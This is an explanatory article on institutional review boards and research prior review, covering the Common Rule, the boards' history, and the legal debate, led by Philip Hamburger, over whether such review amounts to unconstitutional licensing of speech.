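# Prior Review of Research and the Charge of Censorship: Ethics Boards, Biosafety Committees and AI Licensing

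## How prior review of research works

Prior review requires a body to examine and approve a planned activity before it can begin. For research on people, that body is an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can approve, change or refuse a study. It may be part of the research institution or engaged from outside. Most American boards work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation (45 CFR 46) that sets out when and how they review research. Federal agencies adopted it together in 1991, and the current text is a revision known as the 2018 version. It applies to research that those agencies conduct or support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar rules to trials of drugs and devices, whoever pays for them. Other committees review other hazards, such as biosafety committees for work with engineered genetic material or dangerous organisms.

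The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 2,303 active institutional review boards in the United States as of April 2021, run by 1,780 organizations (*Institutional Review Boards*, 2023). It excluded 1,130 registered boards that had reported no federally supported or FDA-regulated studies. Universities housed 56 percent of the boards it counted. Independent boards, which have no ties to organizations that conduct or sponsor research, made up 2 percent, but they reviewed 48 percent of the research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

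### One study before a board

Suppose a sleep researcher at a state university wins a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to test a new insomnia drug on 200 volunteers. She writes a protocol, which sets out whom she will recruit, what she will do to them and what could go wrong, and sends it to the ethics board with a draft consent form. She may not enroll anyone until the board approves the study.

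Whether a study needs ethics board review depends on how the Common Rule defines "research" and "human subject." Research is any systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." This definition depends on the work's purpose; its danger is considered later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information or biological samples from them "through intervention or interaction," or uses private information or samples that identify them. Giving someone a pill is an intervention and asking them a question is an interaction, so an interview study can meet both definitions as fully as a drug trial does. The 2018 revision narrowed the definition of research. *Changes in Definitions*, a guide from the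 hospital group McLaren, lists oral history, journalism, biography and literary criticism among the activities that the rule now deems not to be research.

The next step is to sort the study by risk. If she had planned only an anonymous questionnaire about sleep, the study would probably be exempt, though under federal guidance someone other than the researcher should decide that. If she had planned to interview poor sleepers and draw a little blood, the study might qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced board member reads the protocol alone. Expedited review is open to listed kinds of study with no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no more likely and no worse than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. The reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it. A study of an experimental drug goes to the full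 board.

A board has at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a person whose main concerns lie outside science, and a person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest do not take part in the review. For a full review, a majority of members must meet, including at least one nonscientist.

The members ask whether the design keeps risks as low as it can, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given what the volunteers may gain and what knowledge the study may produce. For the insomnia trial, that means weighing groggy mornings, possible dependence and occasional bad reactions against the chance of better sleep and the value of learning whether the drug works. The rule contains no formula for this comparison. Under it, however, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as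 effects on public policy, as risks, because the board's job is to protect the people in the study. Members also check that the researcher keeps data confidential and chooses her subjects fairly, without turning to prisoners or clinic patients just because they are easy to recruit.

The board reviews the consent form separately. The form must explain the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits in words a volunteer can follow, and since the 2018 revision it must present the key facts early. If the team collects identifiable blood samples, the form must state whether anyone may remove the names and use the samples in later research. A board can waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The insomnia trial poses more than minimal risk, so a board could not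 waive consent for it.

The board can then approve the protocol, require changes or refuse it. It might, for example, require the researcher to exclude long-distance drivers, add a check-up in the second week, or rewrite a sentence that oversells the drug. If the board refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher reply. University officials may block a study the board has approved but may not approve one it has refused. The Common Rule sets no deadline for the decision and creates no appeal to an outside body.

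The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. If the study went to the full board, the board reviews it again at least once a year while it runs. According to Health Information & the Law, an online legal guide, the researcher must report unexpected risks and must get the board's approval before making any change, except one needed at once to remove a danger to her subjects. The board can suspend or end its approval if she departs from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. AmeriCorps, the federal service agency, included that power when it adopted the same rules in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024).

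Violating the Common Rule can put funding and careers at risk, but it carries no fine or prison term. An institution that does research with support from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) files an assurance that it will comply, and HHS can withdraw support if it does not. The institution disciplines its own people. The historian Zachary Schrag points out in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009) that scholars who disobey a board risk losing funding, degrees or promotion. Federal inspections are rare. The HHS office in charge of the Common Rule told GAO that it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. GAO later wrote that, in December 2025, HHS reported that staff cuts would slow its work on deciding how many boards to inspect and which ones.

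### Where the boards came from

Ethics boards began inside the government. In 1953 NIH opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, and required a committee of its own scientists to review studies there. The legal scholar Margaret Riley writes in *Federal Funding and the Institutional Evolution of Federal Regulation of Biomedical Research* (2011) that NIH designed the arrangement to leave researchers as free as possible. NIH did not require the same review at the universities it funded, and by Schrag's figures its research grants grew from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million ten years later. One of the scandals that followed became public in 1964, when New York newspapers reported that a respected cancer researcher, working with NIH money, had injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for their consent.

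In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, extended the Clinical Center's method to universities. The Public Health Service would now pay grants only if colleagues at the researchers' institution had first reviewed how they planned to protect their subjects. This was the first federal requirement for review boards outside the government. It is often credited to an article by Henry Beecher, a professor of anesthesia at Harvard, that came out four months later. The article, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described a series of studies by leading researchers that Beecher thought unethical or questionably ethical. Schrag counts 22 studies. Riley gives more than fifty, all but two without informed consent. Riley's figure fits the larger collection from which Beecher chose his published cases.

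Stewart's policy was plainly about medicine. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation behind it, later insisted that its drafters never meant to cover surveys, questionnaires or records. But James Shannon, the director of NIH, thought a scientist with a needle caused less trouble than one who probed an insecure person's sex life. During the summer of 1966, social scientists warned that local committees might be overzealous, know too little about other people's fields, or be used by one faculty faction against another. They also feared that committees might approve proposals without scrutiny. The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought the idea absurd because anthropologists worked with informants who trusted them, not with "subjects." In December the Public Health Service extended review to the behavioral and social sciences anyway, and in 1971 its parent department applied the requirement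 to all the research it sponsored. Schrag, who worked through the department's papers in the National Archives, concludes that officials did think about the social sciences, "just not very hard." They borrowed a safeguard from medicine without looking into alternatives.

Prior review moved from grant policy into law after another medical scandal. In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service had spent forty years observing the effects of syphilis on 399 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without offering them treatment, although penicillin had been the standard remedy since 1943. The Service had itself required prior review from its grantees since 1966. Congress held hearings, nearly all of them about medicine, and in 1974 passed the National Research Act. Any institution that applied to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare for money to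 do "biomedical or behavioral" research on people now had to set up a board. The word "behavioral" reflected senators' worries about behavior modification in prisons and mental hospitals, and it helped to bring psychology, and in time the other social sciences, permanently under the boards. The act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named the principles that boards still use: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

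Nineteen federal departments and agencies besides HHS now follow either the old or the revised version of the Common Rule. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS announced that it was considering another revision that would widen exemptions for some low-risk research.

### Permission beforehand, punishment afterwards

The main legal objection to review boards comes from the history of printing. A government can control what people publish by punishing them afterward, through a prosecution or a suit for damages, or by stopping them beforehand, through a licensing requirement or a court order. Stopping them beforehand is called prior restraint, and American courts distrust it far more than punishment after publication, even where the state could lawfully punish the same words later.

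Whether the state acts before or after publication determines who has to make the case. Once a book is published, readers have it, and the state must find the author, bring a case and prove it in open court. Under licensing, the author must persuade a single official, who can keep the book from everyone by refusing it or by not acting on it. The official also has an incentive to refuse, because he will be criticized if he approves a harmful book, but hardly anyone will know if he blocks a good one.

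The example comes from England, where the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges that sat without a jury, regulated printing by decree, most fully in 1637. No book could lawfully be printed until a licenser had approved it. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger notes in *The New Censorship* (2004) that the crown delegated much of this work. Bishops, judges and university officials did some of the licensing, and the printers' guild helped enforce it. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and set up its own licensing system two years later. John Milton attacked that system in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a license. He argued that licensers would be no wiser than the authors they judged, that truth gains from an open contest with error, and that it insults a grown scholar to make him carry his manuscript to an overseer like a schoolboy. He accepted that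 the authorities could still suppress a book that proved harmful after publication.

Licensing ended in 1695, two decades after Milton's death, when the House of Commons let the last licensing statute lapse. The reasons had more to do with the printers' monopoly, fees and delays than with any theory of liberty, and prosecutions for seditious libel continued. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press accordingly, as freedom from restraint before publication but not from punishment afterward for publishing something unlawful. Educated Americans knew Blackstone's work when the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791. Courts have since read the amendment to limit much punishment after publication as well, but licensing remains especially suspect.

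Courts decide many free speech cases today using one of two tests, which differ in how much the government has to prove. Strict scrutiny applies when a law targets speech for its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. Few laws pass this test. In 2015 the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Arizona town's sign code, which let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding and applies when a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally. The government needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden speech more than that interest requires. The Court used this test in 1968 to uphold the conviction of David O'Brien, who had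 burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, because the government had reasons for wanting draft cards intact that didn't depend on what he meant by burning his.

Hamburger argues that IRBs have revived licensing in a milder form, since professors and students must get permission even to ask people about their political opinions. Researchers had been complaining of censorship for decades before he wrote, mostly to little effect. Some defenders of the boards say they regulate risky conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The American Association of University Professors argued in 2001 that no scholar has a right to federal money without giving assurances about the safety of research subjects. Others point out that paying damages afterward does not restore an injured volunteer's health. The dispute now extends to laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and to proposals that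 companies get government approval before they train or release the most capable AI models.

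## The case that review boards license speech

Hamburger gave the charge of censorship its fullest legal form, but other scholars had made it before him. In 1979 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the forerunner of HHS, proposed to require board approval even for studies it did not fund. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in an article that the plan was a prior restraint on speech and the press, and therefore unconstitutional. Three other scholars answered in the same journal that courts did not treat First Amendment rights as absolute and that the subject called for balancing. The department nonetheless dropped the direct requirement, but Hamburger argues that officials then reached the same end by less open means.

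Jack Katz, a UCLA sociologist who observes and interviews people for his research, told colleagues in 2002 that boards behave like classic censors when they demand prior approval for questions any resident of the country may ask. Katz (2007) collected cases, including one in which Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to measure how often shops in a poor, mostly minority neighborhood illegally sold single cigarettes. Prosecutors promised in writing not to charge anyone, but the board still blocked the study, saying researchers should not give store clerks an occasion to break the law. Katz thought boards in such cases protect businesses and agencies from unwelcome findings. He wanted boards to publish their rules in draft and open their files, so that researchers could see when a board had treated similar proposals differently.

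Hamburger's 2004 article makes a narrower charge than Pool's and supports it with six claims:

1. The First Amendment absolutely bars the government from requiring a license to speak, write or print words.
2. The federal regulations on review boards set up a licensing system, because researchers must get permission before they begin.
3. The system targets speech and the press, because the regulations define research by its aim of producing general knowledge, which people state in words.
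4. The government imposes the system through unconstitutional conditions on its grants and through state tort law, which leaves a university open to negligence suits if it does without a board.
5. The injuries that research causes do not justify licensing.
6. Licensing does serious harm of its own, by delaying, altering and discouraging research.

Hamburger's argument fails if research is conduct rather than speech, because he accepts that the government may license dangerous conduct. It also fails if universities set up boards by free choice, because the First Amendment limits only the government. He includes the claim about injuries for readers who think the ban on licensing words is only a strong presumption. If the ban is absolute, no injury could justify an exception. He also does not strictly need to show that boards do harm, because in his view Congress violates the amendment simply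 by making a licensing law.

### Licenses and injunctions

Hamburger uses "verbal" speech to mean words, numbers and other language of the kind people have traditionally spoken or printed. The Supreme Court has extended the First Amendment to films, parades and nude dancing as well, and it allows the government to license some of these activities. Hamburger does not object to that licensing. Two parades cannot use the same street at once, so someone has to decide which goes first. He complains that the Court accepted exceptions for these newer freedoms and now writes as though the old freedom from licensing of verbal speech had exceptions too.

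He thinks much of the confusion came from injunctions, which are court orders that forbid a particular person or company to do something. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court extended the ban on licensing to some injunctions. A state judge had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters, and the Court overturned his order because it worked much like censorship. But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Lawyers have since cited that remark to show that even the ban on prior restraints has exceptions.

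Hamburger answers that the exception applies only to injunctions. The government could forbid everyone to publish certain troop movements and get an order against a newspaper about to publish them. It would not follow that everyone who writes about the army must first show the manuscript to an official.

Two cases from the 1970s fit his distinction. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that same year, after others published similar material. Both times officials had to single out a publication,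 go to court and give a judge their reasons. Other editors could go on printing without the permission that a licensing law would have required them all to seek. Hamburger also worries that licensing affects people's habits, because citizens who feel they need the government's permission to speak will find it hard to hold that government to account.

His ranking is open to question, because an injunction silences a publisher as completely as a refused license does and can be more dangerous to disobey. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against civil rights leaders who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of a court order, and it did not let them argue that the order was unconstitutional. Two years later it overturned a minister's conviction for joining the same march without a permit, because the city's permit law gave officials too much discretion. A speaker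 can ignore an invalid licensing law and defeat the prosecution, but usually has to obey an invalid injunction until a court lifts it.

The Court has not adopted an absolute rule against licensing words, either. It applies a heavy presumption against any prior restraint, but the government can try to justify one. The case that helps Hamburger most is *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938). Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious tracts in Griffin, Georgia, where an ordinance required the city manager's written permission to distribute literature of any kind. The Court struck down the ordinance regardless of the city's motive and recalled Milton's attack on the licensers.

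Other law is harder for Hamburger to explain. In 1980 the Court enforced an agreement under which Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to submit his writing to the agency before he published it. Hamburger treats this as one person's waiver of one use of his rights. Federal law also forbids companies to offer most new securities to the public until a registration statement takes effect. He replies that even if this requirement is constitutional, it does not follow that the government may license research. Each answer is plausible, but together they make the rule look more like a very strong presumption than an absolute bar.

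Robert Levine, a Yale physician and a leading defender of the boards, wrote in his 1986 textbook on research ethics that critics who spoke of prior restraint were using a rhetorical device. He cited the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe to show that the First Amendment does not bar every prior restraint, asked critics to use the term only in its proper sense, and declined to take the debate further. Levine was right about the doctrine, but the presumption against prior restraint still requires the government to justify one, and he did not explain how it would.

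### What a board can control

To show that review amounts to licensing, Hamburger imagines a history student studying women active in a 1964 campaign for equal voting rights. She wants to write to some of them and ask what they remember. Under the rules as he read them in 2004, she must first submit her project and her planned questions to a board. At most universities she cannot apply in her own name, so a professor has to pose as the principal investigator. She may read library books about the women without permission, but if one of them lends her letters that another wrote in 1964, she needs approval to read them for her paper. She would not need approval to read the same letters out of curiosity.

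The board can tell the researcher to warn the women she is studying about the dangers of taking part. It can ask her to leave out their names and to destroy any notes that identify them when she has finished. If she goes ahead without asking for approval, no board can grant it afterward, even if the work was harmless.

The letters are the same whether or not she is doing research. She needs permission only because she means to learn something general from them, which makes the comparison with licensing persuasive. In one respect, modern review even reaches further than 17th-century licensing. *Real Censorship of Reading, Research, and Writing in Libraries and Universities*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that authors then needed a license to publish but not to do their research.

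The revised Common Rule, however, excludes oral history, so the student could probably write to the women today without asking a board. A political scientist who asked the same women the same questions to test a theory about why people join protests would still be doing research under the rule, though her interviews might be exempt. The revision narrows Hamburger's point, but whether researchers need permission still depends on their purpose.

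Boards seldom refuse a study outright. Instead, they ask for changes or let the researcher withdraw the proposal. Hamburger cites a report that boards ask for changes in more than 80 percent of the proposals that need their approval. He sees the same pattern in the 17th century, when licensers approved most manuscripts but sometimes struck out passages first. Many of the changes concern the consent form. Hamburger argues that a board can use even this form to restrict what a researcher may record or publish, and that sufficiently grim warnings will drive volunteers away and stop the study without a formal refusal.

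Some boards have claimed more power than the rules gave them. David Wright, who taught creative writing at the University of Illinois, wrote an essay for the *Kenyon Review*, a literary magazine, about his moral dilemma when a student handed in a piece suggesting involvement in a gang-related murder. Wright gave the students invented names. After the magazine accepted the essay, the university's board accused him of "bad research practices" because he had not asked the students' permission. According to the head of his department, the board's chair threatened to stop publication unless Wright withdrew the essay.

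Wright's colleagues came to his defense, and in May 2002 a board official told him that the essay did not count as research after all. He published it. Since the board ended up agreeing that the essay was outside its authority, the episode is little evidence of what the Common Rule required. It does support Hamburger's complaint that the definition of research was so loose that a board could try to suppress a literary essay, and that an author might need influential friends to resist.

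### The exchange with Richard Epstein

Hamburger restated his case in "Getting Permission" (*Northwestern University Law Review*, 2007). Its main theoretical point, as the title suggests, is that licensing differs from other prior restraints because people have to ask for permission. It also puts more weight on negligence law. By then HHS no longer openly pressed universities to apply the federal rules to studies it did not fund. Universities kept applying them anyway, Hamburger argued, because the government had already made board review the accepted standard of care, and a university that skipped it would be easier to sue.

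Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar, criticized the boards in the same volume. He thought their reach was dangerous, but he attributed the constitutional debate to "ingenious arguments." He said the constitutional attack treated the rules as a "garden-variety form of prior restraint." In his view, the rules took their authority from conditions on grants and governed conduct, and any burden on speech was incidental to protecting health and safety.

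In *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?* (2007), Hamburger answered that boards make researchers change their questionnaires, conversations or publications at least 100,000 times a year, by his estimate. He doubted that anyone could call a board's most common activity incidental. But restrictions on speech can be frequent and still incidental, as when a law against blocking traffic stops many marches. Hamburger argued more persuasively in the same reply that the government treats disturbing ideas and unsettling questions as health risks in their own right, so a board that protects health in this sense is controlling speech on purpose.

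He partly agreed with Epstein about prior restraint, conceding that an ordinary prior-restraint argument would be hard to win. He said that his own argument was about licensing and that he was not predicting how a lawsuit would turn out. He wanted to show that the Supreme Court's doctrines had made licensing look legitimate and needed rethinking. Parts of the 2004 article were less cautious, calling the regulations probably unconstitutional even under the Court's existing doctrines.

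Hamburger then took the argument to a wider audience. Columbia Law School's *The Threat to Academic Freedom on Campus* (2009) reports a panel at which he called the boards probably the "most widespread violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history" and said that in medicine they suppress knowledge that would save lives. His chapter "IRB Licensing" (2014) appeared in a book on academic freedom, and Columbia's list of his publications (2021) includes a 2015 piece titled "HHS's Contribution to Black Death Rates." The titles suggest that his emphasis shifted from what the First Amendment forbids toward what universities and patients lose.

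Some critics of the boards argue from academic freedom rather than the Constitution. George Annas, a scholar of health law, would exempt all surveys and interviews of adults from review. But in New Rambler Review's *Research Censorship on Campus*, he doubts that boards are government agencies, even at public universities, because their members do not work for the government and answer only to their own institution. This objection is stronger for private universities than for public ones, since courts ordinarily treat a state university's decisions as acts of the state. Annas is more persuaded by the argument that universities should never impose prior restraints on speech, as a matter of academic freedom.

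### Permit systems that courts accept

The ban on licensing may have exceptions that cover the boards. The Supreme Court has upheld some permit systems for expression, but only where officials follow certain procedures.

The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, a theater manager in Baltimore, showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It left states free to require licenses for films, provided that the censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect a film. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must also either license the film or go to court to stop it, and the court must then decide promptly. The justices reasoned that a person whose job is to censor will be less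 alert to free expression than a judge.

Hamburger does not think these safeguards could justify licensing words. He reads *Freedman* as a concession for moving pictures and suggests that the government could not require a license for the words of a soundtrack played alone, however good its procedures.

The Court also requires that officials have standards to follow. An ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, let the mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper boxes on sidewalks largely as he saw fit. The Court struck down that part of the ordinance in 1988, although nobody had shown that he had misused his power. An official with no rule to apply can punish a newspaper for its opinions and give some other reason, and editors who know this may soften what they print.

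*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) set a more lenient test. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged the rule. Officials had to decide within 28 days, could refuse only on grounds listed in the ordinance, and had to give their reasons. An applicant who lost could appeal within the park district and then go to court. The Court unanimously upheld the system, holding that the *Freedman* procedures were unnecessary because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Such a system still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a court check their decisions.

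The right test for a review board depends on whether its review is aimed at speech. A board that reads a researcher's questions and weighs the importance of what she might learn looks more like a film censor than a parks office. Defenders would say that the board examines the effect on volunteers and is not concerned with anyone's opinions.

The Common Rule gives boards more guidance than the mayor of Lakewood had, because it lists what they should consider, but it does not set how much risk is too much. HHS's guidebook said that this judgment "often depends upon prevailing community standards and subjective determinations," and that different boards might therefore reach different results. Katz reports that Brigham Young University's board blocked an anonymous survey of gay Mormons about their church, while Idaho State University's board saw no problem with the same design. Katz also reports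 that one board objected when a Black researcher wanted to study only Black women in prison, while another allowed a white researcher to interview only white people because questions about career hopes might upset Black people. Katz went looking for such cases, so they do not show how often boards behave this way, but they show how much discretion the rule leaves boards.

There is also some experimental evidence. Honeycutt and Weiss, in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, describe a 1985 study in which the psychologist Stephen Ceci and his colleagues submitted proposals that differed only in political significance. The study found tentative signs that boards were more likely to block the politically sensitive ones. In a more recent experiment, the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues asked people to act as reviewers. As plainly unethical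 proposals became rarer, the participants began to reject doubtful ones they would have approved earlier. They were not trained board members, but the result suggests how a reviewer without a fixed standard could become stricter as research becomes safer.

The Common Rule falls furthest short on promptness, because it sets no deadline. Maryland's film law failed partly because, in the one reported appeal, the exhibitor waited four months for a first court ruling. A law professor told Hamburger that she waited five months for permission to record the memories of an 81-year-old woman who had fought in the 1944 Warsaw uprising, and worried that the woman might die first. Honeycutt and Weiss, who write about the experience of researchers at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, mention a project on public records that was delayed almost a year.

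By *Freedman*'s standard, the burden of proof is also on the wrong side. A board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every requirement, so a researcher who leaves the members in doubt loses. A board that refuses does not have to go to court. Even the American Association of University Professors, whose 2001 report had defended review as a condition of funding, has complained that the regulations provide no appeal. The researcher gets written reasons and a chance to reply, as an applicant in Chicago would, but the reply goes to the same board. Canada's national policy goes further and lets a university's appeal body overrule the ethics board, according to *The Canadian Model* (Nichols, 2015).

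*Falling Short of Fundamental Fairness*, an article in the *Creighton Law Review*, bases a separate constitutional objection on these gaps. It argues that the regulations violate the right to due process because they give boards such broad discretion and researchers so few of the usual procedural protections. The argument is vulnerable because due process applies only when the government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The article has to show that refusing a study takes away a researcher's liberty, which defenders of the boards deny.

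If *Freedman* governs, the regulations fail on the burden of proof, the deadline and access to a court. Under *Thomas* they have a better chance, since the Common Rule lists criteria and requires reasons, and a researcher at a state university could ask an ordinary court to review the decision. But the comparison of risks and benefits is vague, so the court would have little basis for judging the decision. The government could repair most of these defects without abolishing the boards, by adding a deadline, an outside appeal and a rule that doubtful cases be decided in the researcher's favor. Honeycutt and Weiss support proposals from the Academic Freedom Alliance, a group of professors, including clearer risk thresholds and more openness about decisions. None of this would satisfy Hamburger, because researchers would still need permission.

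### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided whether review boards violate the First Amendment. John Robertson, a legal scholar who defended the boards, noted in 1982 that neither scientists nor institutions had challenged Congress's power to make review a condition of funding. He expected the Supreme Court to side with Congress if anyone did. More than thirty years later, Nichols found that most lawsuits over boards arose from medical research, and that the few challenges by scholars to their own universities' boards had produced no judicial opinions. The Creighton article says that researchers have contested refusals on due process grounds rather than First Amendment grounds.

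Hamburger cites two related cases. In 1991 a federal district court struck down a condition in an NIH award that required Stanford researchers to get government approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results. That condition was plainly a federal agency's restraint on words, whereas a review board approves the study that precedes publication. In 1999 another federal court heard the case of a dental student whom Boston University had expelled for slow progress. He could not finish his research because his adviser had not obtained board approval for it. Hamburger uses the case to show how the rules can hurt students, not as a ruling on free speech.

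The wider law offers little guidance. McDonald, in an article on the First Amendment and scientific research, reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the law on the subject is "ill-developed."

The lack of rulings is weak evidence that the boards are lawful, because researchers have good reasons not to sue. Nichols points out that a scholar who fights a board spends time and money and may lose face, while one who makes the changes gets a study to publish. Hamburger adds that researchers fear antagonizing people who will judge their next proposal, and that the lawyers they consult tell them the First Amendment protects almost nothing absolutely. When historians tried to free oral history from review in 2003, they negotiated a statement with HHS that oral history interviews, in general, fell outside the definition of research, and did not raise the Constitution. Many boards went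 on reviewing the interviews until the 2018 revision.

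## Whether research is speech or conduct

Most replies to Hamburger start from the claim that boards control what researchers do to people but leave researchers free to say what they like about it afterward. Much of what boards review is indeed conduct, such as drawing blood or giving a volunteer a pill. Hamburger's answer depends on when those acts need permission. Under the Common Rule, the same act may need a board's approval or no approval at all, depending on whether the person performing it hopes to contribute to "generalizable knowledge."

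Hamburger contrasts this trigger with drug regulation. The FDA's approval requirement applies to anyone who wants to market a new drug, whereas the Common Rule applies to an activity only when someone does it in order to learn. He argues that the government could require a license to handle monkeys or give them drugs, but could not require one only for handling monkeys in scientific research, any more than it could do so only for research inspired by the Bible. He also imagines a Newspaper Review Board, whose rules hardly anyone would call a regulation of conduct. Before investigating anything, reporters would have to promise the board that they would warn their sources, collect signed consent forms and avoid causing anyone worry or stigma.

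Hamburger also makes a weaker, more literal argument that a rule about general knowledge is a rule about the statements that express it. In his reply to Epstein, he adds that the Belmont Report describes this knowledge as something "expressed" in theories and principles. But laws often define an act by its aim. Burglary is entering a building in order to commit a crime, and few people would say that burglary laws punish thoughts. A law might likewise use the aim of learning to identify situations in which people face a particular danger.

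Defenders then have to identify the danger, and their best candidate is a conflict of interest. A doctor is supposed to do what is best for a patient, but a doctor running a study also wants data, and may be tempted to take an extra blood sample or keep a volunteer in the trial too long. Chen (2015), in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws*, defends review partly on this ground, arguing that researchers have too much at stake in their own projects to be relied on to protect volunteers.

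### The same question from a reporter and a sociologist

Suppose a newspaper reporter and a sociologist interview the same thirty workers from a closed factory. Both ask whether the workers have taken opioids since losing their jobs, and both keep the workers' names in their notes. The reporter wants a story about the town and needs nobody's permission. The sociologist wants to know whether losing a job makes people more likely to take drugs, and a federal grant pays for her study. Before she starts, at least one member of an ethics board must check how she will protect the names, because an answer could keep a worker from getting his next job or draw the attention of the police.

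If a court applied strict scrutiny, the sociologist would probably win. The government would say that it is protecting workers from exposure, and a court might accept that interest as compelling. But the rule looks poorly tailored to the danger, because a thief could steal the reporter's notebook as easily as hers, and no board inspects the reporter's. The government could also use milder means, such as requiring researchers to lock up names and punishing those who don't. It already issues certificates meant to let researchers refuse to identify their subjects in court.

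Intermediate scrutiny, the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, which concerned draft-card burning, would make for a closer case, because the government needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. The check on how the sociologist stores names would probably pass, because a leak would harm the workers whatever anyone thinks about unemployment and drugs, and courts applying this test do not require the least restrictive rule.

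If the board also asked whether her question would upset the workers, its review would be harder to defend under the First Amendment. Hamburger notes that the National Science Foundation has told boards that upset, worry or stigma can be reason enough to refuse a study. HHS's guidebook warned that people may feel guilty just from talking about their own selfishness. Such harm comes from what the words mean to the listener. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade fee system, which let an official charge more if he expected a hostile crowd. The Court held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral basis for regulating speech. A board that asks how important the sociologist's findings would be is judging content even more plainly.

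Hamburger doubts that the regulations pass *O'Brien*. The test requires the government to have the constitutional power to make the rule, which he calls an open question for research. He also thinks the government's interest is related to suppressing expression. He warns that the test may miss censorship that the public likes, because officials who respond to popular worries about research rarely seem to be suppressing ideas. These doubts are fair when applied to interviews but weaker when the danger is physical.

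Suppose a nurse takes a tube of blood from a bus driver to check his cholesterol, and a week later another nurse takes one for a study of cholesterol in shift workers. Only the study needs a board's approval. Drawing blood expresses nothing in either case, so a court might ask for little or no justification for this rule. The driver benefits from his doctor's test but may get nothing from the study, so the study involves a real conflict of interest. The clinic's nurse needs a license to practice, but not approval for each patient. A reporter needs no license, though he too may press people to tell him more than is good for them. The conflict of interest therefore helps to explain why the law treats research differently from medical care, but much less why it treats research differently from journalism.

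Case law gives Hamburger some support even on the blood draw. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Buying ink is not speech, and a state may tax ink, but this tax singled out the press. The Court struck it down even though nobody had shown that the state meant to punish any newspaper. If researchers deserve the same protection as newspapers, the government needs a strong reason to burden their use of needles without burdening anyone else's. The driver's physical safety might well be a strong enough reason, but the government would have to show that it is.

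### Whether the First Amendment covers experiments

The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the Constitution protects a right to do research, as *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* points out. Legal scholars took up the question in the 1970s, when genetic engineering led to calls to regulate laboratories. Their answers differ mainly in how they connect an experiment with the publication that follows it.

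One approach treats the experiment itself as a message. Davidson took it in *First Amendment Protection For Biomedical Research*, which he wrote as a law student in 1977. He relied on a case in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had displayed an American flag with a peace symbol attached, because the man meant to convey a particular message and onlookers were likely to understand it. Davidson argued that research is mainly expressive too, because scientists work in order to communicate their findings, and he would have required the government to show a compelling interest before restricting it. The comparison is strained because someone watching a biologist pipette fluid into a dish would usually receive no message. And if an intention to publish later turned an act into speech, a journalist could claim protection for a burglary committed to get a story.

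Robertson (1978), in *Scientist's Right to Research*, argued that research deserves protection because it has to come before scientific speech. A government that could stop experiments at will could keep findings out of journals without censoring them. He also defended the review boards as constitutional, citing both the First Amendment and Congress's power over its own spending. In 1979 he reportedly said that scientists were fond of the "rhetoric of rights." His positions are compatible because the government can restrict a protected activity if it has a good justification, and the safety of people in experiments is one. On his view, the state may control how scientists experiment on people but must still recognize that their search for knowledge has constitutional value.

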